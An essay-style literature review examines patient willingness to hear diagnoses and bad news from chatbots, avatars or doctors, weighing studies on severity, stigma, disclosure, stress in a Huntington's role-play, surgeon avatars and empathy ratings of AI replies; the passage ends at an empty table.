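The clearest evidence that people are less willing to consult chatbots about serious health problems comes from *Health chatbots acceptability moderated by perceived stigma and severity* (Miles, West and Nadarzynski, 2021). It surveyed 237 people in the UK, recruited through Facebook advertising, in the early summer of 2019. For each of a range of health problems, from head lice to coughing up blood, participants rated on a five-point scale how willing they would be to use a general practitioner (GP), a chatbot, or the two combined for diagnosis and treatment advice.

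| Health problem | GP | GP with chatbot | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, less stigmatised | 4.65 | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| Severe, more stigmatised | 4.20 | 3.44 | 2.85 |
| Mild, less stigmatised | 3.51 | 3.46 | 3.52 |
| Mild, more stigmatised | 3.51 | 3.41 | 3.44 |

For mild problems, people were about as willing to use the chatbot as the GP. For severe problems, willingness to use the GP was 0.91 points higher on average, while willingness to use the chatbot was 0.80 points lower. This interaction is stronger than in the invented example because the two scores move in opposite directions. The paper gives two values for the test statistic, 118 in the text and 188 in a table, but both are far too large to be explained by chance.

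Scores for the GP with a chatbot stayed between 3.41 and 3.46. Adding a GP made the chatbot much more acceptable for severe problems but made no real difference for mild ones. Patients therefore seem to value clinician oversight most when they are frightened, and a hospital might save its doctors' time by not requiring it for mild problems such as head lice.

These ratings measure acceptance, not trust, so they agree with what Mayer and colleagues found for preference but don't answer the question about trust. The participants were also an unusual group, since about 73% were women, 65% were over 45, and most had never heard of chatbots before the survey. In 2019 most health chatbots followed fixed rules, and people who have since used a large language model may imagine something much more capable.

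Robertson and colleagues found no such effect of severity. Some participants read that they might have leukaemia, which could kill them, and others that they might have sleep apnoea, in which interrupted breathing was disturbing their sleep. Among the 2,472 people in the main analysis, the disease made no significant difference to whether they chose the AI clinic. Across the whole study, 47.1% chose it, after weighting to match the US population.

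Several differences between the studies could explain this. Each American read about one disease, while the British participants rated mild and severe problems in the same sitting, which would encourage them to contrast the two. Sleep apnoea is also much more serious than head lice. Perhaps most importantly, the Americans kept their family doctor whichever clinic they chose, but the British participants had to imagine the chatbot working alone. Someone coughing up blood has a practical reason to refuse a consultation with only a chatbot, because it can't listen to their chest.

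If this last explanation is right, severity makes people want a doctor involved, and they object less to AI once they have one. That would fit the opinion polls, in which people were more comfortable when a clinician could overrule the software.

Neither study shows who people want to hear bad news from. In some versions of Robertson and colleagues' experiment, the family doctor promised to talk the results through, while in others the diagnosis would arrive the next day as an electronic message. This had no significant effect on which clinic people chose. But the promise or the message applied to both clinics, so the experiment could not have detected even a strong dislike of learning about leukaemia from a message.

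The focus groups in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* bear more directly on delivery. Participants rated their comfort with several uses of AI from 1 to 5:

| Use of AI | Average comfort |
|---|---|
| Taking notes during the visit | 4.24 |
| Reviewing radiology images | 4.00 |
| Supporting the doctor's decisions | 3.94 |
| Portal messages | 3.68 |
| Virtual human giving a new diagnosis in place of the doctor | 1.68 |

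Focus group participants rated AI 4.00 for looking at scans but 1.68 for telling a patient about a new diagnosis through a virtual human, which nobody gave a 5. Most of them would apparently let AI help to find a tumour but not tell the patient about it. The comparison is imperfect because the virtual human replaced the doctor, while a scribe or a decision aid leaves the doctor in the room. Focus groups are also small, and members can influence one another. But the gap is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

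Interviews in Northern Ireland, reported in *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, suggest why patients and clinicians both want a person present. Patients wanted to hear from a human when they needed support, such as when getting bad news. Clinicians wanted to see patients because they learn from how patients look. An experienced nurse described noticing from a patient's face on a ward round that they hadn't understood, and going back later to talk. An avatar with a sympathetic voice might satisfy some of the patients' wish for support, but it wouldn't help the nurse, who would no longer see the patient's face.

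### Whether embarrassment makes chatbots welcome

Mayer and colleagues found lower trust for embarrassing subjects than for good news, and they report no shift towards chatbots when the subject is embarrassing. Many people who design health chatbots expect them to do well with such subjects because a machine can't be shocked. This would make chatbots welcome only if people chose them over doctors for these subjects. Embarrassment could also have a weaker effect, narrowing doctors' lead over chatbots without removing it.

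Much of the optimism goes back to *It's Only a Computer* (2014), in which Gratch, Lucas and colleagues had adults from the Los Angeles area talk to a virtual interviewer that asked about their sleep, their symptoms and what they were proud of. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer and others that a person in the next room did. Regardless of what they had told participants, a person controlled it in some sessions and software did in the rest.

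People who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged (16.5 versus 18.6 on the questionnaire's total score) and less effort to make a good impression. Whether a computer or a person was actually in control made no difference to either measure. One participant said, "A human being would be judgmental," and gave that as the reason for having shared so much.

The experiment is a good test of what belief alone can do, but participants were comparing the avatar with an unseen stranger who watched them on a screen and answered in recorded phrases, not with their own doctor. One complained about people in the other room "listening in", a reasonable objection that has little to do with doctors. The researchers also measured how people felt about disclosing, not what they disclosed, and didn't measure trust or concern about privacy. Of the original 239 participants,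 154 remained after the researchers excluded those who hadn't believed what they were told and made other exclusions.

When researchers use a doctor as the alternative, the advantage mostly disappears. Miles and colleagues recommend chatbots for sensitive subjects because stigma raised their acceptability, but it rose only from 3.02 to 3.14 on the five-point scale, and the GP stayed well ahead at 3.85. The increase came entirely from severe problems, where stigma cut the GP's lead from 2.14 points to 1.35, partly because people became less willing to see the GP. Stigma did not make the chatbot more acceptable for mild problems, where it would be safest to use.

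In the vignette study by Riedl and colleagues, shame did not seem to drive people towards chatbots either. The study included psychiatry partly because mental illness carries more stigma than a knee problem, yet participants were less willing to disclose information to the chatbot in psychiatry than in the other three specialties. In all four, they were most willing to tell a human doctor. They also felt that the chatbot invaded their privacy most, so these participants, at least, do not seem to have found a machine more private.

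Psychiatry compared least favorably with other specialties when the doctor used an AI system. Riedl and colleagues suggest that patients imagine the psychiatrist's attention moving from them to the screen. It is also possible that patients are uncomfortable both because the doctor might judge them and because the computer might keep their information.

Riedl and colleagues also built a statistical model in which trust, distrust and perceived invasion of privacy explained 99% of the differences in willingness to disclose, but real attitudes are almost never that predictable. In the same model, greater distrust went with greater willingness to disclose once trust was taken into account, which makes little sense. The participants answered the same sets of questions 12 times over about half an hour, and they were probably expressing one general like or dislike of each partner. Their ranking of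 the partners is more believable than the model.

Many diseases are both severe and shameful, so a fair test of the effect of shame has to hold severity constant. *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians* (Guo and Chen, 2025) did this by comparing AIDS with heart disease. In the study, 249 students in Beijing read a chat in which a patient described symptoms and received a diagnosis from a doctor, an AI or an AI working with a doctor. All three used the same text format, so differences between in-person and on-screen consultations did not affect the comparison.

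Stigma did not significantly change how the students rated the three sources relative to each other. Those who read about AIDS reported more guilt than those who read about heart disease (3.57 against 2.79 out of 7), but this did not lead them to favor the AI. The students found the doctor's diagnosis more credible than the AI's (4.85 against 4.55) and were about equally comfortable telling either one personal things.

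Guo and Chen infer that patients' need for a diagnosis outweighs their concern for privacy. That may be true of people with AIDS, but the participants were students of about 19 who imagined having the disease for a few minutes, so they didn't need a diagnosis and had little to hide. Each group also had only about 40 students, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of stigma.

Explanations had a much larger effect than stigma. When the source explained how it had reached the diagnosis and why it recommended the treatment, its credibility rose from 4.20 to 5.12 and its perceived empathy from 3.36 to 4.77. Students also became somewhat more comfortable disclosing personal information. Explaining raised the doctor's perceived empathy more than the AI's. However, every student read the short chat first and the longer one with explanations second, so some of the improvement may come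 from getting used to the source or from the longer conversation. The design can't separate these effects from that of the explanation.

Unlike the polls, this experiment found no benefit from having a doctor work with the AI. The students may have barely noticed the doctor. When Guo and Chen asked them to rate each source's autonomy, they rated the supervised AI much closer to the unsupervised one than to the human. Patients may not be very reassured by a doctor they never hear from.

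Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) tested disclosure most directly in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* They asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Hallucinations are among the hardest things to disclose. One group imagined a doctor in person, one saw a phone chat with a "Dr. Johnny Doe", and one saw the same chat with an AI called MindGuideBot.

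| Partner | Willingness to disclose | Feeling uninhibited | "I had a chat with a machine" (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, face to face | 4.78 | 4.76 | 3.10 |
| Doctor, by chat | 4.23 | 4.52 | 5.12 |
| Chatbot | 3.85 | 4.44 | 5.92 |

People were most willing to disclose information to a doctor in person. They felt no less inhibited with the chatbot than with a doctor, whether in person or on chat, which contradicts the theory that people talk more freely to machines. Alsaad and colleagues conclude that people disclose less to chatbots than to humans, but their figures support this only for the in-person doctor. The difference between the chatbot and the doctor on chat could easily be due to chance.

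A bigger problem, shown in the last column, is that many people who saw the chat with Dr. Doe thought they were looking at a machine. A doctor's name and a small picture apparently aren't enough to convince people that a human is typing, which is understandable now that so many companies give their chatbots human names. The experiment therefore compared a doctor in person with two chats that both seemed fairly automated. Its results are good evidence that people would rather confide in a doctor in person, but they show little about whether people would rather type to a doctor than to a chatbot. Patients who message a real doctor may also suspect that they are typing to a machine.

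Alsaad and colleagues suggest that distrust, worry about data and a lack of authenticity hold people back, but they measured none of these.

### Hidden from whom

People who have used chatbots often describe them more favourably. In *Exploring Body Image Awareness With a Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agent*, young adults who talked to a chatbot about their bodies said they felt freer than they would with a person. One said there were questions she wouldn't ask a human, especially one she didn't know well. In *Patient experience and psychologists' attitudes toward AI in psychological treatment*, patients with social anxiety valued an AI assistant partly because nobody could see them using it, and one hadn't told friends about it. The patients still felt that something was missing compared with a human therapist.

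The people in these small groups had agreed to use a chatbot, so they are likely to be more favourable than most. But almost none of the experiments required participants to use one, and the results may differ partly because using a chatbot is different from imagining one. They may also differ because the alternatives did. The woman in the body-image study compared the chatbot with a stranger, as did the participants in the avatar experiment, while the alternative in the vignettes was a doctor, whose job is to hear such things and who can do something about them.

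For some people, the alternative to a chatbot is telling nobody. *Mental Distress, Label Avoidance, and Use of a Mental Health Chatbot*, a US survey, found that the wish to avoid the label of mental illness was the only significant predictor of chatbot use among distressed participants. The effects were small, and the researchers recruited people through an online marketplace for paid tasks. But the same wish is known to deter people from going to mental health clinics. A chatbot could be useful to them even if nearly everyone else would rather see a doctor, and their answers would barely affect the average in a survey of 1,000 people.

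A chatbot may spare patients a listener's judgement without making them anonymous, so it matters whom the patient wants to hide from. Australian adults in *Conversational AI or a human professional for mental health advice?* preferred professionals for privacy and the handling of sensitive information. They preferred AI, by a wide margin, for cost and ease of access. People may therefore use a chatbot for a private problem because it is free and immediately available, not because they think it will keep their information private.

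Participants in *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, a project on sexual health among ethnic minorities, were more comfortable giving a chatbot sensitive health information than details that would identify them. A chatbot on a public website can ask about symptoms without asking for a name, but a hospital usually has to know who the patient is. If the hospital puts its chatbot behind a login and copies the answers into the medical record, it will probably lose most of the advantage of anonymity.

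## The same bad news from a doctor or from an apparent AI

People who rate a chatbot in a survey are guessing how they would feel. Mayer and colleagues instead had 163 volunteers talk with either a doctor or an apparent AI in a Heidelberg role-play about Huntington's disease. The researchers predicted that the AI would be more stressful than the doctor, but volunteers found it less stressful.

### How the role-play worked

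Genetic tests can detect Huntington's disease decades before the first symptoms, so a healthy volunteer could imagine having it without having to imagine feeling ill.

Each session had two conversations. In the first, the volunteer heard about a new screening procedure and learned that a saliva sample suggested a one-in-three chance of having the disease. In the second, after a break of five to ten minutes, the volunteer learned that a genetic test was positive. Both conversations covered the symptoms, the course of the disease, the treatment options and the likely effects on the volunteer's life. The only personal part was a search of the volunteer's family tree for relatives who might have had the disease, which was meant to draw the volunteer into the story.

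Three male researchers of similar age played all the doctors. They also operated the chatbot and the avatar, choosing prepared lines from a menu and typing their own replies when needed. Like the doctors, the avatar was a brown-haired man in white, and the chatbot displayed a still picture of him. The researchers excluded volunteers who heard less than 80% of the script, so all four groups got nearly the same information.

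This makes the comparison fairer, but it also makes the doctor rather stiff and takes away much of what he can offer. A doctor following a script can't do much of the Emotion step in SPIKES, which depends on responding to the patient's reaction. To keep the data anonymous, the researchers also identified volunteers by code, never by name, which may seem normal from software but cold from a man across the table.

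Right after the second conversation, volunteers rated how stressful and how challenging they had found it, each from 0 to 100. The average of the two ratings was their stress score. They also answered questions about what they remembered and how real the situation had felt. The researchers collected saliva from each volunteer five times, starting before the first conversation and ending just before the volunteer left, to measure cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress.

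### Less stress with the apparent AI

| Average result | Doctor in person | Doctor by video | Chatbot | Avatar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of volunteers | 45 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Stress (0 to 100) | 63.3 | 63.7 | 51.1 | 53.0 |
| Credibility of the situation (0 to 100) | 47.9 | 45.3 | 45.0 | 31.9 |
| Open questions, share correct | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Multiple-choice questions, share correct | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
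| Questions about what they saw, share correct | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

Stress averaged 63.5 across the two doctor groups and 52.1 across the two AI groups, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (p = .004). The difference was a little under half a standard deviation (d = -.46), so the groups overlapped a lot. If you picked one volunteer at random from the doctor groups and one from the AI groups, the one who had met a doctor would report more stress roughly 63% of the time.

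No two of the four groups differed significantly. Each of those six comparisons involves only about 80 people and has to meet a stricter standard because there are several of them, while the combined comparison uses all 163. Mayer and colleagues describe combining the groups as exploratory, although it was a natural way to test their prediction, which was about AI and human doctors in general. The experiment is decent evidence that this apparent AI was less stressful than these doctors, but it can't show that the chatbot in particular was less stressful than a doctor in the room.

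The researchers had reasons to expect the opposite. Other studies had found that people dislike medical AI partly because they expect to lose human care. Studies had also found that support from another person can calm the body under stress. In a study of Japanese medical students during the pandemic, only offline communication was associated with lower stress.

In both of the less stressful formats, the chatbot and the avatar, volunteers believed no human was talking to them. Distance doesn't seem to explain the lower stress, because the doctor on video was as stressful as the doctor in the room. Typing doesn't seem to explain it either, since the avatar spoke aloud and its stress score was close to the chatbot's.

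The cortisol results point the same way but are weaker. Cortisol is a useful measure here because volunteers can't easily change it to match what they think a researcher wants. It fell during the session in all four groups, so the bad news did not, on average, cause a lasting rise. Volunteers probably arrived tense and then relaxed. Cortisol fell about one and a half times as fast in the combined AI groups as in the doctor groups, on the researchers' logarithmic scale (p = .009). Of the separate formats, only the avatar differed significantly from the doctor in person (p = .046). After the researchers adjusted for factors such as age, smoking and room temperature, the combined difference was still significant but the avatar difference was not.

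Hoorn and Winter (2017), in *Here Comes the Bad News*, found something similar with a robot. They showed 134 Dutch participants a video of Alice, a small robot that looked like a little girl, talking about a diagnosis of a rheumatic disease. These participants liked the robot and its message more than 115 people in an older study had liked a human doctor and the doctor's message, and they were more willing to follow the medical advice. But because the comparison relied on the older study, the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to the robot or the doctor. Some participants may also have rated Alice more favorably because the robot was new to them.

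### Relief from being judged, or news that felt less real

Mayer and colleagues suggest that volunteers may have felt less judged by an AI. People are watched when they talk to a doctor, and role-playing with a stranger can be embarrassing. In the earlier avatar experiment by Gratch and colleagues, people who thought they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged. *Designing and Evaluating a Digital Family Health History Tool for Spanish Speakers* describes similar relief among users of VICKY, a virtual character that takes family medical histories. One man felt comfortable because "there's nobody looking at you". The comparison is fairly close because the Heidelberg volunteers also had to discuss their families' illnesses, although VICKY's users weren't getting bad news.

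Cortisol may be especially sensitive to being judged. In *Aurally impressed, yet not more stressed*, people faced a committee in virtual reality. Reported stress rose even in the group with the easier task, but cortisol rose only in the high-stress group. The faster fall in cortisol in the Heidelberg AI groups could therefore reflect less worry about being judged. But a virtual committee can still raise cortisol, so an avatar isn't calming just because it is artificial.

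The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the Heidelberg researchers didn't ask volunteers whether they felt judged. And in a study by Alsaad and colleagues, people asked to imagine a mental health consultation felt no less inhibited with a chatbot than with a doctor. If the Heidelberg volunteers were relieved mainly because they didn't have to act in front of a researcher, we could infer little about real patients, who aren't acting.

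The other explanation is that the news felt less real. The researchers measured this, which the paper calls credibility, by asking whether volunteers had at any moment felt that they "might actually have Huntington's disease", from 0 (not at all) to 100 (very strongly). Credibility was lowest with the avatar, but the differences were not significant among the four groups (p = .093) or between the two combined groups (p = .098). On a separate question, volunteers rated the avatar conversation as less realistic than the other three.

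Volunteers who found the situation more credible also reported more stress. Each extra 10 points of credibility was associated with about 5 more points of stress with the doctor in person, and less than 2 more with the avatar. Mayer and colleagues describe the avatar's pattern as reversed, but in their figures the relationship is in the same direction as the doctor's and weaker.

If the AI reduced stress only by making the news less believable, volunteers who believed it equally should have been equally stressed. The averages and slopes in the paper imply these stress scores:

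| Felt they might have the disease | Doctor in person | Doctor by video | Chatbot | Avatar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (0) | 38 | 47 | 36 | 48 |
| Very strongly (100) | 90 | 85 | 70 | 64 |

Among people who didn't believe the news at all, there was no clear difference in stress between doctors and AI. Among those who believed it strongly, hearing it from a doctor was much more stressful. This is evidence against the idea that AI caused less stress only by making the news seem less real. The chatbot result is too, since the chatbot was nearly as credible as the in-person doctor but had the lowest stress score.

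It also weakens the idea that volunteers were embarrassed about acting in front of someone. Embarrassment should have affected the unbelievers at least as much as the believers, because they knew most clearly that they were acting. Perhaps a human messenger makes frightening news more intense for people who take it seriously. But these scores are for the two extremes of the scale, and only the avatar's slope differed significantly from the in-person doctor's. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because someone who felt shaken might conclude afterwards that they must have believed it.

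Adding a group that gets good or neutral news would test these explanations. If the doctor still caused more stress than the apparent AI, the volunteers would probably be reacting to the doctor's presence, but if the difference disappeared, the bad news would have something to do with it. In *The influence of “bad news” and “neutral/good news” on patients' perception*, a study of 186 cancer consultations, patients rated their doctors' empathy lower after bad news, with a median of 44 out of 50. Either the news affected how patients saw their doctors or the doctors handled those conversations worse.

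Less stress isn't necessarily better, either. A patient who stays calm after hearing about a fatal disease may be coping well or may not have taken it in, and a stress score from a few minutes later doesn't show which. A patient who hasn't taken it in could put off treatment or fail to tell relatives who might carry the same gene.

Mayer and colleagues connect the avatar's low credibility with other studies in which people trusted human doctors more, but credibility and trust are different. The consent form had said that the test was pretend, so a volunteer could trust the doctor completely and still feel sure of not having Huntington's disease. The experiment therefore can't show whether the AI lost anyone's trust.

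The volunteers were also very different from most people who get a grave diagnosis. Their median age was 23, nearly four in five were women, and the researchers excluded people with serious chronic illness, partly to get valid cortisol measurements. The volunteers received 25 euros and didn't actually have the disease. No real AI took part either. A person was behind the "AI", so it understood questions as a human would. Some volunteers noticed odd pauses, but most didn't actively question whether the system was running on its own. A current language model would pause less, but it might also say something untrue about the disease.

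Mayer and colleagues conclude that AI may reduce stress in routine medical communication but that hospitals should be careful about using it for critical conversations. The caution is sensible, but the claim about routine communication goes beyond their data, because every volunteer got terrible news.

### What the volunteers remembered

Patients forget 40% to 80% of medical information immediately after a consultation, according to research that Mayer and colleagues cite. The less stressful formats didn't help volunteers remember more, although they should have if stress makes people forget.

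On six open questions, such as which symptoms mark the start of the disease, all four groups got around 40% right. On seven multiple-choice questions, the chatbot group got 86% right, or about six questions. That was significantly lower than the 96% (nearly seven questions) for the doctor on video and the 94% for the avatar, but not significantly lower than the 93% for the doctor in person. Mayer and colleagues write at one point in their discussion that the format made no difference to scores on these questions, which contradicts their results.

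The avatar group did about as well as the doctor groups, so the problem seems to be more with text than with AI. The researchers suggest that people remember information better when they get it in both words and pictures, and that reading something frightening may use up attention. Typing replies might also be distracting. For patients at home, a small loss of recall may not matter much, because they can usually reread a chat, unlike a conversation with a doctor.

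The formats differed most on three questions about what volunteers had seen. The video group scored 0.92, well above the in-person group (0.75) and the chatbot group (0.64). Video may have done better than in-person because a video call shows little except the doctor, while a room has other things to look at. But remembering what a doctor looked like is not much use to a patient, and three questions are a crude test.

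Volunteers with a stronger cortisol response did slightly worse on the open questions, except in the avatar group, where they did slightly better. Timing could matter, since stress can strengthen memory if it occurs during or just before learning but weaken it if it occurs long before. But the researchers tested many combinations of format, cortisol and memory without correcting for the number of tests, so this exception may be due to chance.

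How the doctor talks may matter more than the format. *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care*, a systematic review, describes experiments in which people watched recordings of bad news consultations with or without supportive remarks from the doctor. In one trial, the support lowered viewers' physical arousal, measured by skin conductance, and helped them remember more, but another trial found no benefit for memory. Mayer and colleagues also cite evidence that steady eye contact from a cancer doctor helps people recognise information later. The Heidelberg doctors gave the same scripted information as the AI, so the experiment can't show what a doctor free to comfort people would have achieved.

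### Imagining an avatar that announces diabetes

People who imagine this kind of conversation usually react much more negatively than the Heidelberg volunteers did. *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* describes a focus group of 17 people at MedStar Health, a health system in the Washington area. In one scenario, a physician diagnosed diabetes after a routine blood test, and a virtual human then told the patient over video with no physician present. This scenario scored only 1.68 out of 5 for comfort, compared with 4.24 for AI note-taking.

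Diabetes is much less frightening than Huntington's disease, so its seriousness can't explain why the focus group was more negative. Part of the reason may be that participants were thinking of something worse. One mentioned a brain tumour and said, "I don't want AI telling me that." Another wanted empathy from a doctor for "major lifestyle issues", which are closer to diabetes. The facilitators asked for ratings of the scenario as described, but the mention of a brain tumour may still have influenced them.

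The two studies also measured different things. Comfort with a described use of AI is partly a judgement about how doctors ought to treat people. Someone could find an avatar less stressful than a doctor and still think it wrong for a hospital to use one. The Heidelberg researchers never asked their volunteers whether they would accept an AI for this purpose, and the participants in the MedStar study never met one. So the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that people's discomfort with the idea doesn't reliably predict how stressed they will feel during the conversation.

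Neither group represents patients in general. The MedStar participants had more experience of illness than the Heidelberg volunteers, including cancer, a stroke and a heart transplant, so their objections are harder to dismiss. But the organisers recruited partly through a patient advisory council, and 11 of the 17 participants had graduate degrees.

Participants were more open to using the virtual human after a human had given the diagnosis. One liked the idea of asking it about things forgotten from the doctor's visit, and others thought it could answer questions about medication or diet. Mayer and colleagues also suggest using AI for follow-up, particularly with patients who are reluctant to contact their doctor again.

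### An avatar of the patient's own surgeon

Haider, Prabha and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education*, tested an avatar for that kind of follow-up. Thirty plastic surgery patients at the Mayo Clinic in Florida talked to an avatar of a surgeon who had already treated them. The researchers made the avatar from photographs of the surgeon and a 15-second recording of his voice, and told the patients it was an AI replica.

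The avatar covered only ten routine topics, such as pain and surgical drains. Software transcribed each patient's spoken question, a language model identified its topic, and the system played a video that the surgical team had approved in advance. The AI never composed medical advice. It chose a suitable answer for 297 of 300 questions.

Patients can evidently accept an avatar without mistaking it for a human. All 30 patients agreed that the avatar was trustworthy and its information believable. They rated its eeriness 1.57 out of 5 on average, and none found it unsettling. They noticed flaws, including unnatural eyes, jerky movements and a voice that "didn't sound like my surgeon". Fewer than a quarter found it hard to tell whether the avatar was human.

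Haider and colleagues think that familiarity with the surgeon helped. This is plausible, because a patient who trusts a surgeon has some reason to trust a recording that the surgeon's team approved, even when an avatar delivers it. But every patient knew the surgeon, so we can't tell from this study how much familiarity contributed. To find out, the researchers would need to give some patients the same answers from a stranger's avatar.

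Patients have also accepted doctors' avatars in another surgical setting. In *Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Strabismus Surgery Video-Based Education*, patients watched AI-generated videos about squint surgery that featured avatars of ophthalmologists. They mostly found the avatars natural and often didn't realise that AI had made the videos. Like the Mayo avatar, these videos explained an operation and didn't break bad news.

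The lower stakes probably explain much of the difference from the MedStar group. The Mayo patients were asking about drains, not learning they had a disease, and they needed a clear answer more than comfort. Several liked not having to read a leaflet or wait for someone to call back. The researchers also gave them a list of topics and sample questions, so many were probably asking things they didn't urgently need to know. The conversation lasted three or four minutes, and each patient received $100, which may have made their ratings kinder.

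The trust scores therefore show only that patients believed approved information about routine recovery from an avatar of a surgeon they knew. Haider and colleagues would leave bad news and informed consent to human clinicians, although they didn't test either. They also claim that being open about the avatar increased trust, but they told every patient it was artificial, so they had no comparison group. Patients who had seen deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) before rated the avatar 5% to 10% higher, but with so few patients the difference wasn't statistically significant.

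The patients' main complaint was that the avatar covered too few topics and gave answers that weren't individual enough. Some said that the information "wasn't specific to my surgery". Fixing this would make the avatar more useful but also make its task riskier, because patients who can discuss their own operation with it will eventually ask about a wound that isn't healing, or what the surgeon found.

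## How the AI label changes ratings of empathy and trust

The Mayo patients knew that their surgeon's avatar was artificial. When people read medical replies without knowing who wrote them, they often find the AI's replies more empathic than the doctors'. Yet people trust the same words less, and find them colder, when they are told that AI was involved. Both findings can be true because blind ratings compare different texts, while label experiments keep the text the same and change only what readers are told about AI's role in it.

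### Replies from an unknown author

In 2023, Ayers and colleagues gave ChatGPT 195 questions from AskDocs, a Reddit medical forum. Clinicians who didn't know which replies were ChatGPT's rated 45.1% of them as empathic, compared with 4.6% of the replies doctors had posted on the forum. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old. The doctors were also answering strangers for free, so their replies are a poor guide to how doctors write to their own patients.

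Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that made the same comparison. AI was rated higher in 13 of them, and both exceptions were in dermatology. When they pooled the 13 studies with usable data, AI's ratings were 0.87 standard deviations higher on average, which they equate to about two points on a 10-point scale. A randomly chosen AI reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen clinician's reply about 73% of the time.

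The results behind that average varied widely between studies, and chance explains almost none of the variation (I² = 97%), so a clinic couldn't assume that its own staff would score lower by the same amount. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures of empathy, usually a single question. The raters also judged only text. Even in a study where software read the AI's replies aloud to patients, the raters saw a transcript. These results therefore don't show how empathic an avatar seems.

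*Is More Perceived Empathy Better?* (Mishuris, Murray and Pandita, 2026) discusses a second meta-analysis, which pooled 10 studies and estimated AI's lead at 1.02 standard deviations. The two meta-analyses probably share studies, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. None of the 10 studies measured trust directly.

Length may be part of the explanation. Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, took 100 questions that doctors had answered on a telehealth website and put them to ChatGPT and Gemini in May 2025. Two of the researchers sorted every sentence in the replies by the emotion it expressed, rather than asking for ratings. They then ranked the emotions in each reply by number of sentences.

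| | Doctors | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 194 | 477 | 889 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 9.2 | 9.9 | 11.3 |
| Replies with compassion in second place | 57 | 80 | 51 |
| Replies with fear in second place | 10 | 11 | 33 |
| Replies with hope in second place | 17 | 5 | 10 |
| Replies with no emotion at all | 13 | 0 | 1 |

Neutral, factual sentences made up the largest share of nearly every reply. Burns and colleagues think the chatbots seem kinder because of how they express compassion, not how much of each reply they give to it. A doctor would write "I understand your concern", while a chatbot would tell the patient that feeling lost and frustrated was understandable. But comparing shares ignores length. If a tenth of the sentences in two replies are compassionate and one reply is four times as long, it contains four times as many compassionate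 sentences. The doctors also often began by asking questions, which leaves less room for sympathy.

The chatbots' style has drawbacks for bad news. Under SPIKES, clinicians should give information in plain words and small pieces, but Gemini's replies averaged 889 words at an eleventh-grade reading level. They also contained more fear than the doctors' replies, though the researchers counted any warning of possible danger as fear, so some of those warnings may have been good advice.

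### Whether a stranger can judge empathy

The raters in Howcroft and colleagues' 15 studies were mostly health professionals, students, lay people and stand-ins for patients, and none of them had asked the original question. They can tell whether a reply acknowledges someone's fear, but not whether it eased that fear.

One question from the 2023 collection shows the problem. A 28-year-old whose cardiologist suspected a narrowing of the main artery had read that people who go untreated live to 35 on average. The doctor on the forum wrote "YOU are not a statistic" and explained that the figure described people who never get treatment. ChatGPT acknowledged the anxiety, described the condition and its treatment, and suggested talking to a mental health professional. A stranger might well rate ChatGPT's manner higher, but the person who asked probably wanted to know about dying at 35, and only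 the doctor addressed that.

In a grave conversation, much of the empathy lies in how the clinician responds to the patient's reaction, and a rater who reads only one reply never sees that response. Mishuris and colleagues similarly object that empathy in routine care also depends on timing and on responding to the patient's cues.

Asking the patients themselves would help, but their ratings have limits. Patients rated their cancer doctors as less empathic after bad news, possibly because of the news itself. Mishuris and colleagues also cite a study in which patients gave high ratings to some AI answers that reviewers flagged as potentially harmful. Patients are the best judges of whether they felt cared for, but they may not notice when a comforting answer is wrong.

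Blind ratings are therefore good evidence that AI can draft a message that sounds caring to someone with nothing at stake, but weak evidence that it could comfort a person who has just learned they have cancer.

### The same advice under different labels

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments in which 2,280 people read the same four exchanges, about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. The researchers told one group that a doctor had written the advice, another that an AI had, and a third that an AI and a doctor had worked together. In fact, ChatGPT had drafted all of it and a doctor had edited it.

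People found the advice less empathic and less reliable when they thought AI was involved. In the first experiment, the differences were between 0.26 and 0.29 standard deviations. At that size, if you picked one person who thought a doctor had written the advice and one who thought an AI had, both at random, the first would rate it higher about 58% of the time. If the label had no effect, that would be 50%. In the second experiment, people were also less willing to follow the advice. The label didn't change how easy they found it to understand, so they weren't just rating AI lower on everything.

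Adding a doctor to the label made no difference to ratings of empathy and reliability. This is surprising because people in opinion polls were much more comfortable with AI if a clinician made the final decision. Perhaps oversight matters more when people can compare AI with and without it, as they can in many polls, whereas each person in these experiments saw only one label. People who read that a doctor revised a chatbot's answer may mainly notice that a chatbot was involved.

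At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice. Similar shares saved it when the advice was attributed to AI (18.5%) or a doctor (19.3%), and 22.9% did when it was attributed to both. Saving a link takes little effort, so this shows curiosity more than trust. The result is consistent with the surveys in which many people used AI for health questions without trusting it.

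### When both the text and the label vary

Researchers have to vary the real author and the stated author separately to find out which matters more. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) reports that both affected trust, in an online survey and in a laboratory study that also recorded people's gaze and bodily responses. The clearest figures are in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025), which reused 65 of the 2023 forum questions. Each of the 1,454 American participants read one question and one reply, imagined having asked the question, and rated the reply from 1 to 5.

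| Real author | Stated author | Empathy | Trust in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
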